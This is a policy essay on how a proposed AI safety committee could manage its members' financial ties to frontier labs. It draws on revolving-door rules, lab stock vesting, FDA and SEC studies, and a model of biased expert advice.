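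Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, federal agencies can borrow staff from universities, state governments and nonprofits. The lender usually keeps paying the person's normal salary, and the agency may reimburse some or all of it, so the person can earn more than a federal pay cap would allow. Labs can't lend staff this way because they are businesses.

The Defense Department has a separate exchange program for company employees. According to the Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021), participants are subject to federal ethics law and may not see nonpublic information of business value. They also generally can't do "inherently governmental" work unless the defense secretary requests it. These limits are sensible, and they would rule out this kind of secondment for a safety committee. Reviewing a lab's unreleased model means reading valuable business secrets, and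 deciding whether to block it is clearly governmental work.

### What the US Tech Force lets people keep

The US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025, goes further than any of these. It aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists a year for one- or two-year terms, mostly to modernize government computer systems. Its partner companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, can nominate employees, who may take unpaid leave instead of resigning. By early June 2026, the program had hired roughly 200 people, but only one directly from a partner company, according to OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026).

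Technologists on leave can keep restricted stock units that vest while they work for the government. The director of the Office of Personnel Management argued in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (Kupor, 2026) that making recruits forfeit this pay would be "unworkable", since nearly everyone the program wanted would have some. The obstacle was section 209, the criminal ban on outside pay for government work, but in March 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that continued vesting does not in itself break that law (*Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209*, 2026).

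The opinion is based on a hypothetical employee of a large, diversified public company. The company awarded the RSUs in December 2024, before anyone discussed a government job, and they vest every quarter as long as the person remains an employee. The lawyers looked for an intentional, direct link between the stock and the government work and found none, because the company had fixed the amounts and dates in advance and the same units would vest during other kinds of leave. New awards during government service could be a problem, as could a discretionary award just before or after the company nominates someone.

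This reasoning would not apply well to a safety committee member. The Office of Legal Counsel gave weight to Tech Force staff having mid-level jobs with no role in making policy. It also assumed that they would stay out of every matter affecting their employer. A committee member makes policy, and someone with unvested stock in one lab should stay out of matters affecting any lab. The opinion doesn't cover start-ups, which often use stock to save on salaries, and an unlisted lab such as OpenAI doesn't look much like the company in the hypothetical.

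If the engineer in the earlier example took leave instead of resigning, and the 50,000 RSUs vested evenly over four years, 12,500 would vest each year. At $83 a share, they would be worth about $1.04 million, more than five times the committee salary. Vesting would continue only while the engineer remained the lab's employee, so the lab could stop it by firing the engineer.

Ethics lawyers objected to the arrangement even for ordinary technology projects. Richard Painter, the former White House ethics lawyer, said that advising the government on AI while holding AI stock "would have been a no-go" in the Bush administration, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington asked whether such employees would serve the public or steer decisions to benefit their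 companies. The Tech Force has a fair defense, since a mid-level engineer who repairs a benefits website has little opportunity to help Microsoft, but a safety committee should require its members and technical staff to resign from their labs.

### When a nonprofit pays the salary

Borrowing an expert from a university avoids a direct tie to a lab but can create an indirect one. In 2021 Jason Matheny, a senior technology official in the Biden White House, brought in Benjamin Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to work on AI policy. Both came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it monthly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

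The center received $97 million between 2019 and 2021 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Buchanan later helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic publicly supported those limits in 2025. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz complained that fellows like these might be shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders.

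Buchanan said he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the act to hire AI experts. The evidence of influence is thin. Many people in Washington wanted chip controls for national security reasons, and a funder may choose researchers who already agree with it. Open Philanthropy wasn't paying for Buchanan's White House work, since the government reimbursed Georgetown. But he was on leave from a job at a center that depended on one funder, whose main donor owned part of a lab. In 2025 Moskovitz moved the Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

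If a disclosure form had covered only who pays a member's salary, the answer would have been "Georgetown University." A safety committee that borrows experts should also ask who funds their employer, and whether those funders own part of a lab. It would be simpler to hire the experts directly and pay them enough that they don't need a second employer.

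## Limits on joining a lab after serving

A committee member who owns no lab shares can still lose money by blocking a lab's model if that lab might otherwise have offered them a job. Suppose a member earns $197,200 and could later earn about $557,000, the median for an Anthropic engineer. Over ten years, the lab job would pay $3.6 million more. If a reputation for harshness cut the chance of getting it by ten percentage points, the expected loss would be about $360,000. That is close to the $415,000 a holder of 100,000 Anthropic shares would lose if the price fell 5%, but the member can't sell this interest or put it in a trust as a shareholder could.

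Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026. According to Anthropic, he stepped down that summer to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees are supposed to be financially disinterested, but someone who meets that test could still plausibly become an executive later. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee. He had started running a research center at Stanford only in July, according to Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026), so he probably hadn't been planning the move for long. But outsiders can't check whether a trustee or a committee member was hoping for a job at the lab.

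Former officials from both parties' administrations have joined labs too. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, went to Anthropic in 2025. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, five years after leaving government. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026), from a watchdog group called the Revolving Door Project, lists the moves by Democratic officials. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026), in the group's newsletter, argues that such hires help the industry get lax regulation and lucrative contracts. That may be true of some of them, but a list of moves can't show it. Kelly's institute tested models under voluntary agreements and couldn't block any of them, so its director could do far fewer favors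 for a lab than a safety committee member could.

### The kinds of limit

Legislatures use four main limits on later jobs, often in combination:

- a permanent ban on switching sides in a specific matter the official worked on
- a ban on contacting the former agency for a set time
- a ban on taking certain jobs at all for a set time
- a duty to step aside from a company's matters while seeking a job there.

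The main federal law is 18 U.S.C. 207, printed in govinfo's *Title 18*. It permanently bars former officials from trying to influence the government on someone else's behalf in a matter that involves specific parties and that they worked on personally and substantially. If such a matter was only pending under their responsibility during their last year of service, the ban lasts two years. Senior officials also can't lobby their old agency about anything for one year. The most senior officials, such as cabinet secretaries, face a broader version of that ban for two years.

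These limits don't stop a member from taking a job at a lab. A member could approve a lab's model on Friday and start work there on Monday. Someone else would have to speak to the committee for the lab, but the member could generally tell that person what to say.

The permanent ban is also weaker than it sounds, because each new model would probably count as a new matter. If the lab replaces a model within a year, a ban tied to that model would in practice last only a year. A safety committee's statute could fix this by treating a model, its successors and the safety case they share as a single matter.

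The one-year ban on contact covers every job on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top officials. Otherwise, it generally applies only to people whose basic pay is at least 86.5% of that scale's second level, or $197,220 in 2026. A member on the $197,200 salary used in the earlier examples would be exempt, because that is $20 below the threshold. Special government employees are also exempt if they served fewer than 60 days in their last year, as many part-time experts would. The Office of Government Ethics can waive the ban for some positions if an agency would otherwise struggle to recruit.

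Federal staff seem to notice this threshold. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examined about 22 million payroll records from 2004 to 2021 and found that salaries at 35 agencies clustered just below it. The paper estimates that 31% of staff at those agencies were willing to give up about $11,000 in pay to stay under the threshold. The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2013, and salaries there clustered only after the exemption ended. A safety committee's limits should therefore apply to everyone in a given job, whatever they earn.

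Bans on taking a job are less common. Federal law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank for a year after leading its supervision. State rules for utility commissioners vary. Alaska, for example, makes it a misdemeanor for former commissioners to represent a utility in a matter that was before the commission during their term, according to the Missouri Public Service Commission's *Limits on employment*.

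### Looking for a job while in office

Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* says federal ethics law tries "to regulate what it cannot prohibit", and the rules on job searches are an example. An official who negotiates a job with a company has a conflict of interest under section 208. The ethics regulations in 5 CFR part 2635 apply before negotiations start. An official who sends a company a résumé, or answers its recruiter with anything except a refusal, must stay out of matters affecting that company. Answering "Let's talk when my term ends" doesn't count as a refusal. Officials who file public disclosure reports must also tell their ethics office within three business days of starting to negotiate.

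These rules suit an agency with hundreds of regulated companies. On a safety committee, a member in talks with one lab should stay out of matters involving any lab, as should a member who owns lab shares. A member who spent the last six months of their term looking for a lab job would therefore do almost no committee work in that time. A simpler rule would forbid members to discuss jobs with any lab while they serve, and give them paid time to look for one afterwards.

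### Lengths in the US, Britain and the EU

| Rule | Whom it covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US section 207 | Senior officials | One year without lobbying the former agency, or two for the most senior |
| US banking law | Senior bank examiners | One year before working for a bank they supervised |
| UK rules for officials | Permanent secretaries and others of similar rank | Two years without lobbying government, unless the regulator shortens it |
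| UK rules for ministers | All former ministers | Two years without lobbying government, plus other conditions for up to two years |
| EU banking directive, where a country extends it to rival banks | Bank supervisors | At least three months for staff and six for members of the governing body |

Britain decides many cases individually. The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants guidance* applies the rules to junior and middle-ranking officials for one year and to most senior civil servants for two. The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* impose a two-year lobbying ban on officials at the very top. Under the *Business Appointment Rules for Ministers*, the adviser can call a job unsuitable or attach conditions, such as requiring the former minister to stay out of the new employer's dealings with their old department.

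This flexibility came with weak enforcement. An advisory committee, ACOBA, handled the most senior cases until the government abolished it in October 2025. ACOBA had no power to punish anyone, and its former chair, Eric Pickles, called it "dead in the water, next to useless" (Markson, 2025, *Revolving-doors shakeup*). The prime minister's independent adviser now oversees the jobs former ministers take, and the Civil Service Commission oversees those taken by former officials, according to the Institute for Government.

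In one of its last cases, ACOBA cleared former prime minister Rishi Sunak to advise Anthropic, on condition that he not lobby the government for the company until two years after leaving office. A lobbying ban makes sense for a former prime minister, whose contacts are valuable, but it would be less useful for a safety committee member whom a lab wants for technical knowledge.

EU rules for bank supervisors come closer to what a safety committee needs. A 2024 directive requires waiting periods before supervisors join certain banks and bans them from trading the banks' securities. Unlike the American rules, the text published by the Council of the EU also entitles people to "appropriate compensation" while they wait.

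The directive lets each country decide whether to extend the waiting period to direct competitors of the banks that a person supervised. Ireland chose not to, according to William Fry's *Decisions on Ireland's Exercise of National Discretions under CRD VI*. That may be reasonable in banking, where a supervisor may have dealt with only a few of many banks. But a safety committee rules on every frontier lab, so its hiring ban has to cover all of them. A member barred only from joining lab A could still hope to please lab B by holding up lab A's model.

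### Lenient or tough?

Economists have two accounts of how the hope of a job affects regulators. In the *capture* account, regulators go easy on companies that might hire them. In the *signalling* account, they are tougher, because winning hard cases shows future employers how good they are. Which account applies depends largely on whether employers want expertise or contacts inside the agency.

Some of the best evidence for signalling comes from *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014). The researchers followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later joined private law firms. The researchers judged how tough the lawyers were by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive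 personally.

SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialized in defending clients against the agency had been tougher while they worked at the SEC. Moving to a firm at the 75th percentile of specialization, rather than the median, was associated with 28% higher damages. Criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely. However, the study can't show which companies the lawyers decided not to sue, and a favor would be easiest to hide in those decisions. Results were also weaker on some measures for lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

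A smaller part of the study covered people who had joined the SEC from private law firms, and found no systematic difference in the outcomes of their cases. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to appoint former lab staff.

By contrast, US patent examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to the firms, mostly law firms, that later hired them. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found this by linking over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners also granted 6.2–11% more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, as if they were keeping several job options open. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

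Better applications don't explain these grants, because the patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical specialty, and the patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21–27% fewer citations. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't think explicit deals were necessary, since a tacit understanding would produce the same pattern.

The results are compatible because a firm that defends companies against the SEC can admire a lawyer's victories without having paid the damages. In the patent office, the future employer was the firm asking for approval. A safety committee is much more like the patent office, since the labs would both submit the models and do the hiring. Labs also value people who can find flaws in a safety case, so members would have some incentive to be tough. But a member could demonstrate that skill on one lab's model and go easy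 on another's.

Companies sometimes hire regulators for reasons that benefit the public. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied financial firms' hires of former regulators from 2001 to 2015. Share prices rose by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry on the day of the announcement. In the next quarter, firm-specific share price volatility was about 7.5% lower, and firms also reduced their borrowing. The study found little sign of lighter enforcement or smaller fines in the two years before or the two years after the hire, although it covers only enforcement that regulators made public. Firms seem to have mostly wanted help managing risk, and a lab might well hire a former committee member for the same reason.

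### How long a ban should last

If capture is the main problem, a long ban is better. It delays the reward for leniency, and the managers who would be grateful for a favor may have left by the time the ban ends. If signalling is more important, a long ban does harm because it removes a reason to become an expert and to be rigorous. A ban on contact is a reasonable compromise because it makes a member's connections less valuable to a lab without reducing the value of their expertise.

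Bans don't always change decisions for long. Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, compared electricity prices from 1960 to 1996 in states that adopted revolving-door laws at different times. If commissioners had been generous to utilities in the hope of a job, the laws should have lowered prices. Industrial prices were 5–9% lower for the first four years, but the laws had no significant effect after that. Prices for households and commercial customers didn't change significantly at any point. Utilities may have found other ways to influence commissioners, or rising costs may have forced prices up anyway.

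Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their payroll data to model how officials would respond to other rules. Doubling the one-year contact ban reduced leniency by only 0.11%, partly because staff could avoid the ban by keeping their pay low. Doubling the expected penalty for leniency, for example through better monitoring, reduced it by about 50% but also cut the supply of recruits by 3%. These estimates are sensitive to the details of the analysis. An earlier version of the study found a 2% reduction from doubling the ban, according to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023). The model also provides little evidence about bans on taking a job, which would restrict officials more.

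Ordinary members of a safety committee should probably wait 12 months after serving before working for any lab, and the chair should probably wait 24. After a year, the committee will usually have ruled on newer models without the former member. Publishing each member's votes and reasons, and having outsiders review a sample of them, would probably do more to prevent leniency than a second year of waiting. Everyone should wait 24 months before contacting the committee on a lab's behalf.

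### What bans do to recruitment

The best recent evidence comes from politicians. In *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026) used data from 1968 to 2022 to compare states that had adopted limits on lobbying by former legislators with states that hadn't yet or never did. The laws reduced the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within two years by 5.4 percentage points, from 9.4%. But the number of new candidates also fell by about 15%, and moderates and independents were especially likely to stay away. The evidence on whether the laws deterred better-educated candidates was mixed.

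A 15% fall would reduce the 11 willing candidates in the earlier estimate to about nine, leaving no choice of members for a nine-seat committee. The real effect could be larger or smaller. Few AI researchers want to become lobbyists, so a contact ban would be a small burden for most of them. A hiring ban would burden them far more than it would a typical state legislator, because labs are the main employers in their field.

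Law and Long also looked at 97 utility commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Those barred by law from working on their old cases had served 3.2 fewer years and were 40 percentage points less likely to take a private-sector job. Law and Long found in a related study, *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (2011), that commissioners in states with revolving-door laws had less expertise. The samples are small, and states with such laws may differ in other ways.

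Legislators, by contrast, stayed longer once their states had revolving-door laws. The design of the bans may explain the difference. A commissioner who is later barred from working on cases they handled in office loses more future work with each year they serve, which is a reason to leave early. A legislator faces the same waiting period however long they serve, and can delay it by staying. A safety committee that wants members to complete their terms should rely mainly on fixed waiting periods.

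### The cost of 24 months' paid leave

Suppose the law bars a member from working for any lab for 24 months after serving, and the member receives their full committee salary during that time. The table uses the three rates from the earlier pay estimate and adds 35% for benefits. The last column compares the member's pay with two years of median pay at Anthropic.

| Committee salary | Two years' salary | Cost to the public with benefits | Member's loss compared with a lab job |
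|---|---|---|---|
| $197,200 | $394,400 | $532,440 | $719,600 |
| $317,000 | $634,000 | $855,900 | $480,000 |
| $900,000 | $1.8 million | $2.43 million | None |

If nine members serve four-year terms, an average of 2.25 leave each year, so about 4.5 are on paid leave at any time. At the $317,000 rate, this costs about $1.9 million a year and raises the committee's $17.4 million budget by 11%. A 12-month ban would cost half as much.

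The public can save some of this by letting former members work elsewhere. If someone on the $317,000 rate took a $200,000 university job, the committee could pay only the remaining $117,000 a year. The member would also lose less technical skill than by staying at home. But if the committee deducts the whole salary, the member has no financial reason to take the job, so it would be better to deduct only part of it.

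An unpaid ban would be hardest on members without savings, such as a young academic who has never worked at a lab, and would hardly affect someone who had sold $8.3 million of shares to join the committee. Pay during the ban must come from public funds or the general levy, never from the lab the member hopes to join.

### Making the ban enforceable

The ban is safer in a statute than in each member's employment contract. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, voids nearly all contracts that stop people from working in their field. A few other states have similar laws, and others restrict such terms. These laws mainly concern contracts, so a statute avoids most of the problem. California itself bars many former state officials from being paid to lobby their old agencies for a year after they leave.

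A federal statute could bind members and labs in every state. A state committee would have more trouble enforcing its limits if a former member moved away and joined a lab with no operations in the state. It could still stop the leave pay and demand repayment of earlier amounts if the member agreed to those terms at appointment. Recovering money is much easier than proving that a member was lenient in the hope of a job.

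The law should apply to labs as well as members. A former member might decide that a large salary is worth a fine, but a lab has to keep dealing with the committee if it wants to deploy its models. Each lab could report every year which former members and technical staff it hired, and pay a penalty larger than the person's total compensation if it broke the ban.

Labs could also pay former members through a third party. Most of the patent examiners' new employers were law firms, so a ban that named only the companies seeking patents would not have covered them. An AI statute should cover consulting, board seats and advisory roles, along with work for a lab through a law firm, an audit firm or an investment fund. It should still let a former member join an independent evaluator, as long as they don't work on projects a lab pays for.

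## What happens when independence rules shut out the experts

A rule that keeps conflicted experts off a committee removes both their bias and their knowledge. Whether the committee makes better decisions depends on how biased the experts were and how much less their replacements know. Economists have a simple model of this trade-off. Most of the evidence comes from American committees on drugs, the environment and vaccines. A European court case shows what can happen when the rules are too loose.

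### A model of bias and ignorance

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled an expert who knows more than the decision-maker but wants a somewhat different result. Suppose a safety committee has to choose how freely a lab may release a model, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (without conditions). The right answer is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale, and only the expert knows it. The harm from a mistake is the square of its size, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1. The expert has ties to the lab and always wants an answer higher than the right one by a fixed amount, *b*, which the committee knows.

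If the committee decides without the expert, its best choice is 0.5, and its average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083, which is the variance of a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1. If the expert decides, the answer is always too high by b, so the squared error is b². Letting the expert decide therefore gives a smaller average error as long as b is below about 0.289, the square root of 1/12.

The committee could also hear the expert and then decide for itself, but the expert has a reason to exaggerate. If the committee took the expert's number at face value, an expert with a bias of 0.1 would add 0.1 to it. The committee would expect this and subtract 0.1, and the expert would add more to make up for it. Soon the committee could learn nothing from an exact number and could believe only vaguer statements.

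With b = 0.1, the expert can credibly convey only whether the right answer is above or below 0.3. The committee then picks the middle of that range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. An expert who knows that the right answer is exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is halfway between those two choices, and so doesn't care which one the committee makes. The expert prefers 0.15 when the right answer is below 0.3 and 0.65 when it is above, so there is no reason to lie. The average squared error is 0.0075 in the lower range, which occurs 30% of the time, and about 0.041 in the upper range, which occurs 70% of the time, for an overall average of about 0.031.

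The dividing line is at 0.5 − 2b, so it reaches zero when b is 0.25. Above that value, the expert would recommend leniency whatever the evidence showed, so the committee would learn nothing from the recommendation. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare compares this to asking job applicants whether they would be good employees, since they all say yes.

The table gives the average loss for several levels of bias. The calculations use the same assumptions as lecture notes from Columbia University, and assume that the expert conveys as much information as they credibly can.

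| Expert's bias (b) | Committee decides alone | Committee hears the expert | Expert decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

In every row but the last, letting the expert decide is better than hearing the expert's advice and then deciding without them. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that this holds more generally, provided the conflict is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. Keeping a veto over the expert is usually worse than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme.

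Taken literally, then, the model implies that a moderately biased former lab employee should make the decision. That would be a bad way to run a safety committee, for reasons the model leaves out.

The most important omission is the knowledge of people without ties to labs. Suppose a committee of academics could narrow the right answer to a range half as wide as the full scale. The loss from deciding without the expert would then be only about 0.021, and the expert would do better only with a bias below about 0.144. The case for accepting a conflict therefore depends heavily on how good the available substitutes are.

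The model also assumes that nobody can check what the expert says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with models in which experts can withhold information but can't lie. If the committee's staff can open the training logs, they will soon catch false claims about what the logs show. If the committee knows that an expert has seen a test result but won't discuss it, the committee can assume the result was bad.

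Hearing several experts also helps if their biases differ. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in *A Model of Expertise* (2001) that adding a second expert always improves the decision if the two have opposite biases, but adds nothing if they have the same kind of bias. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* shows that, for some levels of disagreement, a minister does better to hear a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias than to let the junior official decide. An AI committee could get a similar benefit by pairing a former lab employee with a well-informed critic of the lab.

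Two smaller factors left out here favor stricter rules. The committee may not know how large a member's bias is, especially if the disclosure form is poor. Squared error also penalizes a needless delay as much as an equally large error toward release, although releasing a dangerous model could do far more harm. But a member of a nine-person committee has only one vote, so appointing a biased expert is much less risky than letting that expert decide alone.

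### How ties affected votes on drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve particular drugs. Their advice isn't binding, but they vote in public and disclose many of their ties, so researchers can study both the votes and the ties.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) covers 221 FDA drug advisory committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict, but members recused themselves in only about 1% of cases. At the 76 meetings with a vote suitable for analysis, the share of people with conflicts had no clear relationship with the result. Excluding people with conflicts would have made the margin less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favorable at eight, but it wouldn't have changed any outcome.

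Individual votes differed slightly, with people who had any conflict about 10% more likely to support the drug than colleagues at the same meeting. This difference came from people with ties to a competitor, who might have been expected to oppose the drug but were 20% more likely to support it. Ties to the drug's own maker had no clear effect, although only 11 meetings had evidence on this.

A 2005 meeting, just after that period, went very differently. The committee considered whether three painkillers, including Vioxx, were too dangerous to sell. People who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, while people without conflicts cast 56%. If the people who had taken fees had not voted, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

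*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), a much larger study, found a clearer pattern in 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with ties only to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor, compared with members without ties. If a member without ties had a 60% chance of voting in favor, a member with such ties would have about a 69% chance. For members who sat on an advisory board only for that company, the odds were almost five times as high as for members without ties, which would mean a chance of about 88%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no significant bias.

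This result may not justify appointing people with ties to several AI labs. Competing drug companies want different decisions about a particular drug, but all labs may want a lenient safety standard. Someone with ties to every lab might treat them equally and still be too easy on all of them.

Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, are more skeptical that ties matter. They found that members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition had only a weak tendency to vote for approval, and that members with conflicts under a broader definition were significantly less likely to vote for it. Characteristics such as a member's level of expertise explained votes better. In an earlier version of the work, they found that committees with conflicted members matched the FDA's later decisions more often, according to Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds “Conflicts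 of Interest” Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee* (2015). That is weak evidence of good judgment, because the FDA considers its committees' advice before it decides.

Most drug experts seem to have a small bias, and those who advise a single company seem to have a large one. But the sums involved were also small. In one sample of members who needed waivers, the median financial interest was $14,500. A person with $8.3 million of lab shares has more than 500 times as much at stake, so the drug studies are probably a poor guide to how such a member would vote.

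### Whether the FDA could find substitutes

The FDA commissioned a study of whether it could replace its conflicted experts. In *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007) scored the expertise of 124 members from 0 to 1, based on their years of experience, publications and citations. The 32 members with conflict-of-interest waivers averaged 0.40, and the others averaged 0.31. To close that gap, a member without a waiver would need about 14 more years of experience or 260 more publications.

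The researchers then looked for people who could replace 17 members who had waivers. In about 88 hours, they identified 70 candidates, whose average score of 0.54 was higher than that of the members they would replace. Thirty of the candidates had stated in published papers that they had no financial conflicts. These 30 were enough to fill the seats in every field except pharmacology, which needed two people and had one.

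The researchers doubted that this result supported strict rules. When FDA staff ran the same search on the 17 existing members, all of whom had needed waivers, they found direct financial ties for only 11. Three of the other six had stated in print that they had no conflicts. Some of the 30 candidates who appeared independent would therefore probably have needed waivers too. Nobody asked any of the 70 whether they wanted the job. The researchers concluded that it was speculative whether the FDA could put together a committee without conflicts, and that trying would be slower and more expensive.

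The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, argued that the study's data showed the opposite, according to Quality Digest's *FDA Could Find Independent Experts* (2007). In 2008 GAO reported that FDA staff and former committee members generally agreed that the agency and industry wanted the same leading experts. But GAO also said the agency relied heavily on word of mouth and might have had less trouble if it had searched more widely.

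Among members with waivers in the 2007 study, those with larger financial interests were no more expert than those with smaller ones. If that is also true in AI, a committee could exclude people with the largest stakes without losing its best experts. It may not be, because the employees with the most lab equity are mostly early hires who helped to develop the technology.

Losing a committee's only specialist in a field can matter more than lowering its average expertise. Lurie and colleagues mention that a meeting on the heart risks of muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. The committee recommended approval in September 2005. Weeks later, outside cardiologists published an analysis of the same trials, which found about twice the rate of death, heart attack and stroke among patients who took the drug.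 Its makers abandoned it the next year. A cardiologist might not have changed the vote, but the committee needed one to find this kind of problem.

### Limits on waivers and empty seats

In 2007 Congress limited how often the FDA could grant waivers to experts with conflicts of interest. The limit fell each year, from 90% of a base rate in fiscal year 2009 to 75% in 2012, according to the statutory text published by the FDA. In March 2007 the agency also issued stricter draft guidelines of its own, which would have excluded anyone with more than $50,000 a year in industry ties and denied a vote to people with smaller ones.

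On the committee for gastrointestinal drugs, the share of votes cast by people with a conflict fell from about 32% before 2006 to 8% between 2006 and 2010, as Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021) report in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest*.

Drug companies complained that the limits delayed approvals and made it hard to find qualified experts, and Congress removed the limits in 2012. Susan Wood, a former FDA official, and Jillian Mador argued in *Science* that removing them was a mistake. The FDA had never reached the limits, and the rules hadn't reduced its productivity, according to Medical Xpress' *Conflict-of-interest restrictions needed to ensure strong FDA review, analysis suggests* (2013).

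Cooper and Golec, however, found that members' average expertise fell sharply after the law. Members also became more likely to vote for approval, which is the opposite of what the law's supporters probably expected. Both accounts can be right. The FDA may have filled its committees with less distinguished people who had no ties, and less expert members may have found it harder to challenge a company's presentation. For drug committees, strict rules seem to have reduced both financial ties and expertise, but there is no clear evidence that they made votes less favorable to industry.

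It is harder to blame the limits for empty seats. About 30% of FDA's more than 600 advisory committee seats were vacant while the agency was tightening its rules (Pink Sheet, *Advisory Committee Vacancies Remain High As FDA Revs Up Search*), and the vacancy rate was as high as 24% in fiscal year 2012 (Pink Sheet, *Conflict of Interest Reform*). But the rate also rose from 21% to 28% in fiscal year 2024, long after Congress had removed the limits (FDA, *Fiscal Year 2024's Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures*).

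That year the FDA contacted 762 people about attending particular meetings. Of these, 449 attended, only 12 of whom needed waivers. Another 49 dropped out because of potential conflicts, and 264, more than five times as many, dropped out for other reasons. The figure of 49 probably understates the effect of the rules, since people who expect to fail the conflict test may never apply, and the agency may not contact them.

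Some committees were much weaker than average. At the end of September 2024, the committee on obstetric, reproductive and urologic drugs had seven of its 12 seats empty and had received one nomination all year. A new committee on digital health received 300 nominations, but only 47 nominees were qualified and willing to serve. An AI safety committee might also attract hundreds of applicants and still struggle to find anyone who can interpret training evidence.

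### FDA policy since 2025

In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would stop employees of the companies it regulates from serving on its committees where the law allowed. The industry representatives this change removed could not vote, but they were a source of information about companies.

The agency was less strict about other ties. In July 2026 one of its committees considered whether pharmacies should be allowed to make custom medicines from several peptides, which the FDA had restricted three years earlier over safety concerns. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. favored wider access. The committee included experts who promoted peptides (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. A narrow majority endorsed four of the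 peptides despite a lack of good evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*).

A rule aimed only at large drug companies can miss people like this, whose reputation or medical practice may depend on a product. It can also miss indirect funding. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) studied the committee members who are supposed to speak for the public. At some meetings, more than half of them had ties to advocacy groups with industry funding, according to RAPS's *Study*. An AI committee with a civil society seat would need to ask who funds the organizations that nominate people for that seat.

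The FDA is still short of committee members. On September 30, 2026, it announced a nationwide search for scientific experts and consumer representatives (FDA, 2026). It is too early to know whether the new members will be more independent or more expert than the old ones.

### The Environmental Protection Agency's ban on grant recipients

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred anyone receiving an EPA grant from serving on its advisory committees. Pruitt said that members of three committees had received $77 million in grants over three years, and that scientists should choose between receiving grants and serving on a committee. The ban exempted people whose grants went to state, local or tribal governments, and it did not apply to scientists who worked for the industries the EPA regulates.

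A reasonable argument for some rule of this kind is that a scientist whose laboratory depends on an agency might hesitate to criticize it. But EPA grants go through competitive scientific review and don't depend on reaching a particular conclusion. The agency already required members to stay out of matters involving their own grants, and it offered no evidence that grants had biased anyone's advice.

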